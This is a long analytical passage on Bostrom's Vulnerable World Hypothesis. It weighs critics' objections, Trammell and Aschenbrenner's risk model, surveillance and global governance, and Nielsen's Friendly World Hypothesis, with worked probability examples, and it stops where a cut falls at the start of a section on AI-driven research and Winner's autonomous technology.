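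An optimist could reply that the risk from nuclear weapons was never great enough to make states abolish them, and that states would cooperate against something worse. Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". A more dangerous technology might make states more willing to cooperate but also give them a stronger reason to break an agreement, for example by letting them strike first without retaliation. The historical cases can't settle this because no government has yet faced a danger it knew to be a black ball.

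### Motives and the apocalyptic residual

Technology can weaken or strengthen motives for violence. Some scholars of international relations believe that conquest is much less profitable in a post-industrial economy, and that this has contributed a lot to peace. Bostrom worries that a new technology could reverse this change, for example by making farmland or raw materials more valuable. He also expects that a first easy-nukes attack would spread the idea to everyone who might be tempted to copy it.

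When the harm comes from ordinary people, he doubts that any realistic change of heart would be large enough. He imagines an action that saves each person a certain share of annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent would probably tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, the change would protect civilization only if the saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent. He is more hopeful about governments, because changing the attitudes of a few could be enough. A safe first strike would be far less alarming if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

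Bostrom makes a more surprising claim about the apocalyptic residual, which is that halving it would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He explains the idea but not the arithmetic, which can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require to devastate civilization. It could be one, a thousand or a million.
2. Bostrom spreads his belief roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, which statisticians call a log-uniform prior. A requirement of between 1 and 10 attackers is then as likely as one of between 10 and 100.
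3. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the requirement lies between the new size of the residual and the old one. On a logarithmic scale that gap has a width of log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.30 of an order of magnitude.
4. If the possible requirements span six orders of magnitude, and the full residual would have met all of them, the gap contains 0.30/6 of the cases, or 5 per cent. If they span three, it contains 10 per cent.

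With a residual of 8,000, which is 3.9 orders of magnitude above a single attacker, the same method gives a reduction of about 8 per cent.

This is an average, and the effect can be much larger for particular weapons. In the earlier example of a pathogen that needs a single release, halving the number of willing people would lower the chance that anybody is both willing and able from 55 to 33 per cent. Bostrom's average is much smaller because it includes many weapons for which half as many willing people would still be more than enough.

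Ćirković bases his warning that repression could enlarge the residual on what he calls the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat Ye's father to death and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity, and when an alien civilization sends a message, she invites it to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creates would-be destroyers, who then seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends research into deradicalization, which he thinks may be easier with people who have turned against a totalitarian government, because their opposition probably has a rational and moral basis.

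A novel is weak evidence about how many people would react as Ye does. Her main ally is an American billionaire radicalized by environmentalism, and in the real world Aum Shinrikyo recruited in democratic Japan. Even if the effect exists, its size matters. Suppose that surveillance doubles the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 and that everyone in it would attack. If surveillance stops 90 per cent of attacks, the number who get through falls from 8,000 to 1,600, but if it stops only 40 per cent, the number rises to 9,600. The worst system would be harsh enough to radicalize people but too ineffective to catch them, and a new system might well pass through that stage.

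Bostrom's prior also weakens Ćirković's objection. If halving the residual lowers Type-1 risk by about 8 per cent on average, doubling it raises the risk by about 8 per cent. Anyone who uses the prior to argue that deradicalization would barely reduce the risk must also accept that some extra radicalization would barely raise it.

### A model in which safety responds to danger

Some economists have replaced fixed governance with a theory of how much safety people will choose to pay for. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, presented a first draft while he was a summer research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, then analysed a model with a single planner who decides at every moment how much consumption to give up for safety. The annual risk of an existential catastrophe, or hazard rate,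 is

δ = *k* *A*<sup>α</sup> *x*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and *k* is a constant. The remaining share, 1 − *x*, is spent on things such as pandemic detection, or is lost when the planner bans a risky process. α measures how quickly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society could make itself safer by keeping its consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety.

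At first people are poor, and the planner values extra consumption more than extra safety, so it gives up no consumption and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their welfare, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. At some point the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the share it gives up grows. The risk therefore rises and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist who proposed a similar curve for inequality.

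Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of the next dollar to about 35 per cent of what it was if γ is 1.5, but only to about 71 per cent if γ is 0.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if γ is greater than 1, and none if it is 1 or less. In their model, people give up enough consumption for safety only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as they grow richer.

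Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent a year. In it, the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance that humanity survives from now on is about 65 per cent. This result holds even if the planner discounts future welfare at 2 per cent a year, so that welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as welfare today.

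If governance stayed fixed and the planner never gave anything up, the hazard rate would keep rising by 2 per cent a year. Humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next century but only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving two, and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Bostrom predicts roughly this for a world that stays in the default condition, although the catastrophes in the model are worse than the minimum he counts as devastation.

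The response that saves humanity in the simulation is also very large. In the long run, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy falls by about 1.2 per cent a year, halving every 58 years. People still get richer, because technology grows faster than the share falls, but eventually they spend most of what they could produce on staying alive. A world that did this would plausibly have left the default condition. The model therefore supports both the critics' view that governance can respond to danger and Bostrom's view that an ordinary response wouldn't be enough.

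The result depends on the assumption that a single planner sets policy for the whole world. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that models of this kind seem consistent with the data, since societies prioritize safety over growth more as they get richer. But a country gets most of the benefit when it makes its own roads and factories safer, whereas it shares the benefit of making the world safer with everyone. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting online on Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that the model treats policy on existential risk as one global decision that maximizes welfare. Fear of conquest can lead a state to spend money on dangerous technology however rich its people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise says that humanity will follow the curve unless something, such as a lack of coordination,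 prevents it.

The model assumes that a planner can trade consumption for safety on behalf of the whole world. That removes the second feature of Bostrom's default condition, limited capacity for global governance, and with it the coordination problem that worries him. Wealth may make each country want more safety, but the model doesn't explain how rival countries would coordinate to get it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw another conclusion that goes against Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies. If the risk comes from the level of technology, faster progress gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner. In their simulation, a sudden leap of ten years in technological progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) similarly concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive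 and may easily be high. However, they mean progress across the board, and accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce risk more.

The result also changes if the risk comes from making discoveries, which is how they interpret Bostrom's urn. If each draw has a fixed chance of disaster, drawing faster only brings the disaster forward, while stopping could prevent it. Easy nukes would involve both kinds of risk, since one discovery would create the vulnerability and the danger would then continue for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

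### How much warning institutions need

Bostrom's main answer to people who expect institutions to adapt is that there may not be time. Diplomats have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, settle the details and set up a way to enforce it. One country may change its mind while another is being persuaded. Meanwhile, a popular blogger might explain how anybody could misuse a result that a laboratory published the week before. Governments could even start responding after the danger has begun, if people deny it or if nobody can explain it without revealing how to cause the harm.

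If the necessary institutions take 20 years to build, and governments recognize the danger 5 years before anyone can use the technology, civilization is exposed for 15 years. At a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, its chance of surviving that period is e<sup>−0.05 × 15</sup>, or about 47 per cent. The table varies these assumptions. A warning of minus 5 years means governments recognize the danger 5 years after the technology becomes usable.

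| Years to build | Years of warning | Years exposed | Survival at 5 per cent a year | Survival at 1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 78 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 47 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 37 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 20 | −5 | 25 | 29 per cent | 78 per cent |

Twenty years is a reasonable guess for how long a successful agreement takes. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and rich countries took another nine years to stop making most of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima.

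The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives institutions no effect until they are complete. If they reduce the hazard steadily from 5 per cent to zero over the 15 years, the chance of survival rises from 47 to about 69 per cent. Governments also act faster at home than together. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended its surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

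Bostrom could use that example himself. He argues that a surveillance system built carefully in a calm period might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because a frightened government would not need to build a worse one later. He thinks that in a crisis the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. For a residual of 8,000, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

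He therefore considers building the capacity for intensive surveillance in advance and keeping it on standby. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such machinery would be hard to dismantle and very dangerous in the wrong hands. One possible safeguard is to require several independent bodies to approve the system before it can operate, and to show each official only the information they need. Bostrom leaves open how well this would work in practice.

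### Surveillance and world government as remedies

Some critics object less to the forecast than to the conclusions readers may draw from it. A reader who accepts the urn, the default condition and the short warning may conclude that humanity has no political choice but to accept comprehensive surveillance and central power. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that pessimism about political change hides other remedies applies here too. Hobson and Corry expressed a similar worry in the title of a 2023 article in *Global Policy*, where they asked whether "existential security" means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Three years earlier, in the same journal, Sears had proposed existential security as a framework for humanity's survival.

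Ćirković fears totalitarianism more than Bostrom seems to, but he thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom's paper. On his reading, the measures Bostrom suggests become more dangerous to freedom only in proportion to the threat. If humanity is unlucky enough, something like the High-tech Panopticon might be the only way to survive, however much people dislike it. Ćirković also suggests an option Bostrom leaves out, which is that people who settled other planets could test risky technologies far from Earth. He concedes that this is not a near-term prospect.

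A critic can also accept that the threat is real but doubt that a world government would reduce it. Governments have inflicted some of the deadliest events in history on their own people. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, a larger share than Bostrom's threshold requires of the world's population. Under a world government, there would be no neighbouring state to intervene and refugees would have nowhere to go. If that government had to stay in power for centuries, it would have reasons to crush opponents, hold back industries that might create new centres of power, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself.

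Having the power to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee that a government will use it. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the government could forbid the strike. But many states subsidize fossil fuels at home, even though no foreign power prevents them from ending the subsidies. They do it because the people who gain are well organized and the people who lose hardly notice. A world government could face the same pressures on a larger scale.

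Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. In a note he describes a Type-2a vulnerability in which rulers could kill much of their own population, because automated police would suppress any revolt and robots would replace the workers. In another note he allows that either remedy might increase civilization's total vulnerability.

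Bostrom answers the political objection by saying that he offers only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He also limits the powers his argument supports. Police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and global institutions would need to deal only with disputes that could devastate civilization.

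This is a good answer to anyone who says that Bostrom recommends the Panopticon, but a weaker one to critics who find the framing lopsided. He writes "almost nothing" about the downsides because he considers them well known, so readers get a detailed case for one side and have to supply the other themselves. He also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower imposing stabilization on everyone else would in theory be satisfactory. This follows from his premises, but it does little to reassure people who suspect that existential security is a new name for old ambitions.

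Another problem with leaving the costs to be considered separately later is that the power that prevents one catastrophe may cause another. Some of the costs are therefore also deaths from devastation and belong in the same calculation. Suppose that, if the hypothesis is true, the default condition has a 90 per cent chance of leading to devastation, and a global surveillance system would reduce this to 20 per cent. Suppose also that the system has a 25 per cent chance of coming under the control of people who use it to cause an equally large disaster.

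If the hypothesis is 30 per cent likely to be true, the risk of devastation is 27 per cent without the system and 29.5 per cent with it. If the hypothesis is 50 per cent likely, the risk is 45 per cent without the system and 32.5 per cent with it. With these numbers, the system reduces the risk only if the hypothesis is more than about 33 per cent likely. If safeguards cut the chance of capture to 10 per cent, that threshold falls to about 14 per cent. These figures leave out the loss of liberty under a system that works as intended.

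A reader who isn't confident that the hypothesis is false therefore need not favour the Panopticon, since at a one in five chance that it is true, whether the system is justified could depend on how well it is protected. Narrower measures, such as vetting the staff of certain laboratories or checking who buys DNA, are easier to defend because they give nobody the power to rule the world. Bostrom suggests starting with such measures, but warns that they would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

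## Test the defence that the hypothesis is only conditional

Defenders answer the charge of determinism by saying that the hypothesis claims less than its critics suppose. Bostrom's definition contains an "if" and an "unless", and they argue that critics who ignore these conditions are attacking a prediction he did not make. The conditions matter to anyone weighing the dangers of surveillance against the chance that the hypothesis is true, because that person needs to know exactly what would make it true.

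### What the "if" and the "unless" protect

Suppose an engineer warns a town that its bridge will very probably collapse if lorries keep crossing it and nobody strengthens the supports. She has not predicted that the lorries will keep coming or that the bridge will collapse. If the council closes or strengthens the bridge and it stands for another century, her warning may still have been correct.

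The hypothesis has the same form. Development may continue or stop, and civilization may or may not leave the semi-anarchic default condition, so there are four possible futures. The hypothesis predicts devastation in only one of them, where people keep inventing and the world order stays roughly as it is. Bostrom repeats both conditions when he turns to remedies, and people would have to choose to pursue any of the four routes to stabilization he considers. He would have no reason to list these routes if he thought technology had already fixed the future.

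The strongest form of the defence is that evidence of human choice cannot refute the hypothesis. A historian might show that whole societies have turned away from invention, or that rival states have merged into one. The first would show how the "if" could fail and the second how the "unless" could come true, and the hypothesis allows for both.

The defence also fits the paper's modest purpose. Bostrom says his main contribution is a set of concepts for revealing important possibilities. Nielsen praises him for this, because a question can be worth asking before anyone knows the answer.

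The condition "if technological development continues" protects the hypothesis from the charge of determinism less than it seems to, because Bostrom rejects a complete end to invention as unrealistic and ruinous. Compare an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse if lorries keep crossing it, unless somebody strengthens it. If she also believes that the lorries will certainly keep coming, and that the town would starve without them, she is in effect predicting a collapse unless somebody strengthens the bridge. Nearly all the freedom that the hypothesis leaves to society is therefore in the "unless" condition.

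The defence also overlooks a third choice, which is to go on inventing but leave certain technologies undeveloped. Ćirković found the phrase "technological development continues" ambiguous. If it means development that nobody steers, evidence of steering can't refute the hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't apply to the actual world, where scientists already hold back from some experiments. If it means only that research as a whole goes on, the hypothesis does apply, but it would be false if people kept refusing to develop any black ball without changing the world order. Defenders have to use the same meaning when they answer critics and when they advise governments.

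### Some paths and every path

Bostrom words the hypothesis in three ways within a few lines. He first says that the urn contains a black ball, which is a claim about what is possible. He then says that at some "level of technology" civilization almost certainly gets destroyed without extraordinary policing or governance. Finally, he gives a precise definition, which is about what people will attain.

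The word "level" makes it easy to miss the step from the first claim to the last, because it suggests that technologies come in a single fixed order. If they did, people who kept making progress would eventually reach every possible technology, including any dangerous one. But if technology branches like a tree, people can keep making progress without exploring every branch.

Suppose that people have invented A, which makes two further inventions possible:

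- B is a black ball.
- C is harmless and makes two more harmless inventions possible. Each of those makes another two possible, and so on without end.

The urn contains a black ball, so the first claim is true. But a civilization could invent C and then keep developing inventions that follow from it, without ever inventing B. If people would do this, development would continue forever in the default condition without a disaster, and the precise hypothesis would be false. The first claim is true if *some* path leads to a black ball, but the precise hypothesis is true only if *every* realistic path does.

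However, B remains available after people choose C, so the civilization has to pass it over at every later step. Suppose people choose at random among the available inventions. They have two options at first, then three, then four, so the chance of avoiding B is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* inventions. After 1,000 inventions, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. In this tree, a random search will almost certainly reach the black ball eventually.

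The result changes a great deal if people have preferences. If they are only a tenth as likely to choose B as any other option, because of a taboo or a lack of funding, the chance of avoiding it through 1,000 inventions rises to about 48 per cent. That chance still tends towards zero, but takes more than 10<sup>19</sup> inventions to fall to 1 per cent. If B is instead ten times as attractive as any other option, because armies want it, the chance of avoiding it through just ten inventions is about one in 185,000. The tree and the black ball are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how much people want B, and society can influence that.

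The missing premise is that every realistic way of continuing to invent in the default condition eventually leads to a black ball. Bostrom supplies it when he says that "we will eventually reach it". This premise is weaker than his completion conjecture, since it requires only one devastating set of capabilities, but it brings determinism into the argument. The "if" and "unless" in the hypothesis don't defend the premise, because it is about what happens when technological development continues and civilization stays in the default condition.

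Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives a reason to doubt the premise. He thinks people might explore all the lower branches of the tree of technologies but almost certainly won't explore all the higher ones, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially. Almost all possible technologies will never exist, however long and hard people look, so the ideas and institutions that guide the search make a real difference to which ones people develop.

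This argument works well for complicated inventions but is weaker for the simple recipes that create a Type-1 vulnerability. Suppose that each step of a recipe offers ten choices. There are a million six-step recipes, and 1,000 laboratories testing ten a day each would try them all in 100 days. At the same rate, testing every 30-step recipe would take about 20 trillion times the age of the universe. Researchers don't search blindly, so they will find some of the longer recipes too, especially if the early steps are useful in themselves. But somebody is much more likely to come across a recipe that is short and needs only common materials. The premise is therefore more believable for easy nukes than for a weapon that needs a long chain of unusual discoveries.

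There is also a gap in the other direction, because the precise hypothesis refers to a "set of capabilities" and so could be true even if no single invention is a black ball. Nielsen uses the word "dysergy" for discoveries that are only moderately worrying by themselves but much worse in combination. Someone who assessed each discovery separately could approve them all and still miss the danger.

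### What the retreat to possibility costs

A defender who finds the premise hard to support can make only the first claim, that a black ball is possible. That claim is not determinist, and it is very easy to believe because there are so many possible inventions. If there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible inventions and only one in 10<sup>20</sup> is a black ball, ten billion of them are black balls.

But the first claim gives people no reason to expect that they will ever draw a black ball. It gives them a reason to find out roughly where the black balls are and avoid them, as Ćirković recommends when he says that the balls should stay in the urn, but almost no reason to fit everybody with a camera. To justify the cameras, the defender needs the precise hypothesis, or at least a substantial probability that people will reach a black ball, and so has to defend the premise.

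### Whether "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis trivial

A different worry is that the "unless" clause could make the hypothesis fit any outcome. The hypothesis predicts devastation unless civilization "sufficiently" exits the default condition. If "sufficiently" means "enough to prevent devastation", a defender can say that the exit was insufficient if disaster strikes, and sufficient if a dangerous technology arrives and nothing terrible happens. Any danger could be described this way, since it is always true that disaster will come unless people do enough to stop it.

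Even on this reading, the hypothesis includes the substantive claim that continued invention will bring capabilities that a world like today's would very probably not survive intact. That claim might be false, but nobody could tell whether a particular success counts against the hypothesis.

The solution is to define what counts as exiting the default condition before knowing the outcome. Bostrom's definition helps somewhat, because a world can have the condition's three features whether or not a disaster happens in it. States lose the first feature only when they can make it virtually impossible for a small group to carry out a seriously illegal act. His second wording is even stricter, because it requires policing or governance to a "historically unprecedented" degree. Though vaguer in other respects, it is easier to test on this point than his first wording.

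Fire is a useful test case. Anyone can start one with a match, and a single fire destroyed most of the old City of London in 1666. Modern cities still have matches and arsonists, but they seldom burn down. Societies achieved this by changing building materials, installing alarms and enforcing fire codes, and not, as Nielsen points out, by making matches safe. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or over $900 a person.

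This was not an exit by Bostrom's three features, because police still can't stop every arsonist in advance and no world authority runs the fire brigades. The hypothesis would be false if every dangerous technology turned out like fire, so that stronger buildings and ordinary laws were enough. It therefore isn't trivial, since it implies that for at least one set of capabilities, protection of this kind will be impossible, too expensive or too late.

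A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* similarly argues that even a pathogen able to kill billions would not make mass surveillance necessary, since very good vaccines or protective equipment might be enough. Nielsen repeats a half-joking observation, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, that high-containment laboratory space costs at most a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, so a rich and frightened enough society could perhaps secure all its buildings against disease. Bostrom can accept this, because he says that a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, but he would ask what happens in the years before then.

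### What could count against it

Even with a fixed definition of an exit, no single observation could settle whether the hypothesis is true. It predicts a black ball "at some point", so a century without one doesn't refute it. One catastrophe wouldn't prove it either, because the catastrophe might have been bad luck rather than "extremely likely". *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls the question undecidable by statistics until somebody draws a black ball or empties the urn.

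Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense. A cheap technology that immediately killed everyone would refute the idea that the world is safe, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He adds that the hypothesis is about whole collections of technologies, because the danger of any one invention depends on what else exists. He still thinks that evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and that the history of nuclear weapons, pandemics and fire makes it more plausible because all three were hard to foresee.

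Forecasters can do better with narrower, dated claims. Suppose that a kit for designing pathogens has become cheap and common, and that a forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that it is a black ball. Suppose also that, if it is one, it has a 95 per cent chance of devastating civilization within 50 years if the world stays in the default condition. If 50 years pass in that condition without devastation, the probability that the kit is a black ball falls to just under 5 per cent.

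This would be strong evidence about the kit but much weaker evidence about the hypothesis, since the next invention might still be a black ball. But several such cases in a row would begin to suggest that societies can usually cope without an exit. So would a long run of defences that were cheaper than the corresponding attacks, or an attractive weapon that rival states left undeveloped for generations. To argue against the hypothesis, a critic has to collect evidence of this kind. Calling it unfalsifiable is a fair criticism of its wording, but gives no reason to think it's false.

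### When institutions count as technology

Bostrom's broad sense of "technology", which includes institutions, ideologies and ideas, creates a further difficulty, because the danger and the remedy can both be technologies. One of his examples is the "runaway mob", which kills anyone who refuses to join and so keeps growing. He suggests that a new design for an economic system could similarly make organized crime far larger and more damaging. The black ball would then be a way of organizing people. A world government and the staff of a High-tech Panopticon are also ways of organizing people, so those who try to leave the default condition through them are drawing from the same urn.

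The broad definition also makes the hypothesis too easy to confirm. If a new political movement caused a famine that killed 15 per cent of humanity, a defender could call its ideology the technology responsible. Almost every catastrophe other than a natural disaster would fit. The definition also weakens the condition that technological development continues. People will always go on having ideas about how to run things, so the condition would be met in nearly any future with people in it.

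Critics can also use the broad definition, since it counts better institutions as part of continued development. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues from this that some orders of invention are dangerous but no invention is dangerous in every context. Its author assumes that people would be safe if they discovered everything at once, including better ideas about coordination. On that assumption, each black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, and the author concludes that people should invent quickly and on many fronts to find the antidotes in time.

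The essay's main reason for thinking that antidotes exist is that harmless inventions are so common. It estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But even a great many harmless inventions may include none that protects against a particular weapon.

Even if every black ball has an antidote, the black ball may come first. If the order is random, each antidote has an even chance of coming first, so with ten pairs the chance that every antidote does is one in 1,024. Working on many inventions at once helps only a little. If the urn holds 1,000 balls and people draw ten at a time, a given antidote has about a 50.5 per cent chance of arriving before or with its black ball, compared with 50 per cent if they draw one at a time. Inventing faster could help more, because doubling the pace halves the wait for a late antidote, but only if the danger in each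 year of waiting stays the same.

Another disadvantage of institutions as antidotes is that most of them work only if nearly everyone adopts them. If 100 independent groups each have a 5 per cent chance of using a new weapon, the chance that at least one uses it is about 99.4 per cent. If a treaty against the weapon needs all 100 groups to join, and each has a 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance that they all join is about 0.6 per cent. Real groups influence one another, and some treaties work without full membership, but the example shows why continued invention could produce a danger more reliably than its institutional remedy.

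A narrower definition would make the dispute clearer. If "technology" meant only devices, materials, organisms and the methods for making and using them, the hypothesis would still cover all of Bostrom's main examples, and institutions would come in only through the "unless" clause. It would no longer cover his example of the runaway mob. His argument against giving up technology would also be weaker, because ending technological development would no longer mean ending nearly all inventive activity, though it would still be an enormous sacrifice.

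### The Friendly World Hypothesis

A claim that is hard to test is easier to judge against a definite rival. One such rival is Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, the hypothesis that people are extremely unlikely to attain civilization-ending capabilities even in the default condition. Nielsen chose a position that somebody might want to defend, rather than the simple negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, which would have meant that everyone had to accept one or the other.

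Let *p* be the chance that a world that keeps inventing in the default condition attains capabilities that make disaster nearly certain. Suppose "extremely likely" means above 95 per cent and "extremely unlikely" means below 5 per cent. Bostrom's hypothesis then requires *p* to be above 95 per cent, and the Friendly World Hypothesis requires it to be below 5 per cent. Someone who puts *p* at 40 per cent rejects both hypotheses but still has good reason to be frightened. Refuting Bostrom's hypothesis therefore doesn't show that the world is friendly.

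The two hypotheses can also both be true, because they set different thresholds of harm. Nielsen's wording refers to the extinction of civilization, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. If a weapon is certain to kill a fifth of humanity but could never kill everyone, and nothing worse is ever likely to follow, the world is vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's.

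Nielsen's version of the Friendly World Hypothesis also has no "if" clause. It would be true if physics made mass destruction difficult, if people stopped inventing, or if they reliably chose to develop safe technologies. Evidence that societies can steer technology therefore supports it directly.

Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life. He thinks this was sensible while even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the last hundred years of science should make people seriously consider whether it is wrong. He also describes people who don't want to discuss the question, and who in effect adopt the friendly view without having to argue for it. Among those who do discuss it, he thinks intuitions depend heavily on training. A physicist or a security specialist has often seen simple rules produce shocking results, whereas an economist may have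 less experience of this. Readers therefore have reason to distrust their first reaction, whichever it is.

More recently, Nielsen has argued that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could do terrible damage, but humanity was not at risk of extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence, though maintaining that threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost.

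This question is better for most purposes because it allows for change in either direction and makes institutions part of the answer. It needs a measure, which Nielsen doesn't provide. One possibility is the smallest number of people who could devastate civilization and how much it would cost them. A government could try to raise both figures without first deciding whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true.

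### How a conditional reaches policy

A conditional alone isn't enough to decide what to do. The engineer's warning matters to the town only if the lorries are likely to keep coming and nobody is likely to strengthen the bridge in time. Policymakers need the overall probability of devastation, which a reader can estimate by multiplying the probabilities of four steps, each given that the steps before it have happened. The values in the table are illustrative and cover a period of perhaps two centuries.

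| Step | Illustrative probability | Objection that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Technological development continues | 0.9 | Societies could give up invention in general |
| People reach a black ball | 0.3 | Invention is contingent, people can refuse dangerous technologies, and there is no precedent |
| Civilization does not exit the default condition in time | 0.5 | Governance adapts as dangers grow |
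| Devastation follows | 0.9 | Misuse takes skill, and defences can limit the damage |

The product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 12 per cent. If devastation kills 1.2 billion people, the minimum that counts, the expected number of deaths is about 146 million.

Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the result, but some are more open to dispute than others. The first is already so high that raising it to 1 would increase the result only to 13.5 per cent. The second could reasonably be much lower or higher. At 0.05 the result is about 2 per cent, and at 0.8 about 32 per cent. The most important argument is therefore over whether people can avoid black balls while they go on inventing, and the conditional defence does not address it. The third probability depends largely on how much warning institutions get.

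The objection about skill could lower either the second probability or the fourth. If hardly anyone can use a technology, a critic can say either that it isn't a black ball or that it is one but is unlikely to cause devastation. A critic who lowers both probabilities for this reason counts the objection twice.

The figure of 0.3 can also mean two different things. A reader might think there is a 30 per cent chance that people are bound to reach a black ball, in which case the hypothesis has a good chance of being true. Or the reader might be confident that people have a 30 per cent chance of reaching one whatever else is true, in which case the hypothesis is false, because 30 per cent is not "extremely likely". The total is 12 per cent either way. Bostrom's statement that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis is therefore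 too simple, because a reader who is certain that the hypothesis is false can have the same reason to act as one who thinks it has a good chance of being true.

The breakdown also puts steering and governing on the same scale. If better control of research lowered the second probability from 0.3 to 0.2, the total would fall by about 4 percentage points. If stronger institutions halved the third, it would fall by about 6. Doing both would reduce it by about 8 points, less than the sum of the two, because the two policies would prevent some of the same disasters. The conditional itself doesn't favour policing over the control of research. Which is better depends on how much each would reduce the risk, how much money it would cost and how far it would restrict liberty.

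Estimating the four probabilities separately can easily give the wrong overall risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out well or badly coordinated. A well-coordinated world has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a black ball and a 20 per cent chance of failing to exit in time, while a badly coordinated one has chances of 50 and 80 per cent. The averages are 30 and 50 per cent, as in the table. But the worlds that reach black balls are mostly the ones that can't organize an exit, so the chance of both failures is 21 per cent, rather than the 15 per cent given by multiplying the averages. The overall risk is then about 17 per cent instead of 12. If the ability to refuse a technology and the ability to govern it have the same source, improving that source would reduce the risk at both steps.

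## Decide whether AI-driven research makes technology autonomous

People can refuse a dangerous technology, or build institutions to govern it, only while they can control research. AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems. If they did all of it, and nobody could choose its aims or halt it, technology would develop by its own logic more literally than most determinists meant.

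### What Winner meant by autonomous technology

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave this fear its best-known treatment in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used the phrase for any claim that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". The theories he examined hold that technology governs its own "course, speed, and destination", although one would expect human purposes to govern them. Winner took the word "autonomous" from moral and political thought, where it means living under one's own law. He says human will would seem to be the law that ought to govern technology.

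He called the notion of runaway technology "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and was not predicting machines with wills of their own. He wanted to know why so many intelligent people believed the notion. He concluded that they had come to doubt three things they once took for granted: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that technology is a neutral means whose benefit or harm depends on its use.

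Winner also described two ways people might lose control of work they do themselves. In "reverse adaptation", as Mars Hill Audio's *Book excerpt* explains it, people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a school that wants its pupils to write well might buy software that marks multiple-choice tests, and after some years care mainly about test scores. In "technological drift", which The Society Pages describes, people gradually commit themselves to networks of interdependent systems without realizing how hard it will be to withdraw.

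Neither process needs an intelligent machine, so technology could become autonomous in Winner's sense even if people still did all the research. People could also stay in control while AI did all the research.

Winner reports an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who wrote, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman thought talk of runaway weapons distracted from the officials who decided to build them. Winner accepted that this made a great deal of sense and that his own approach was one-sided. He also saw how the idea of autonomous technology could serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed technology for the Nazi regime's crimes, and Winner rejected that defence.

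### Doing the research, choosing its aims and stopping it

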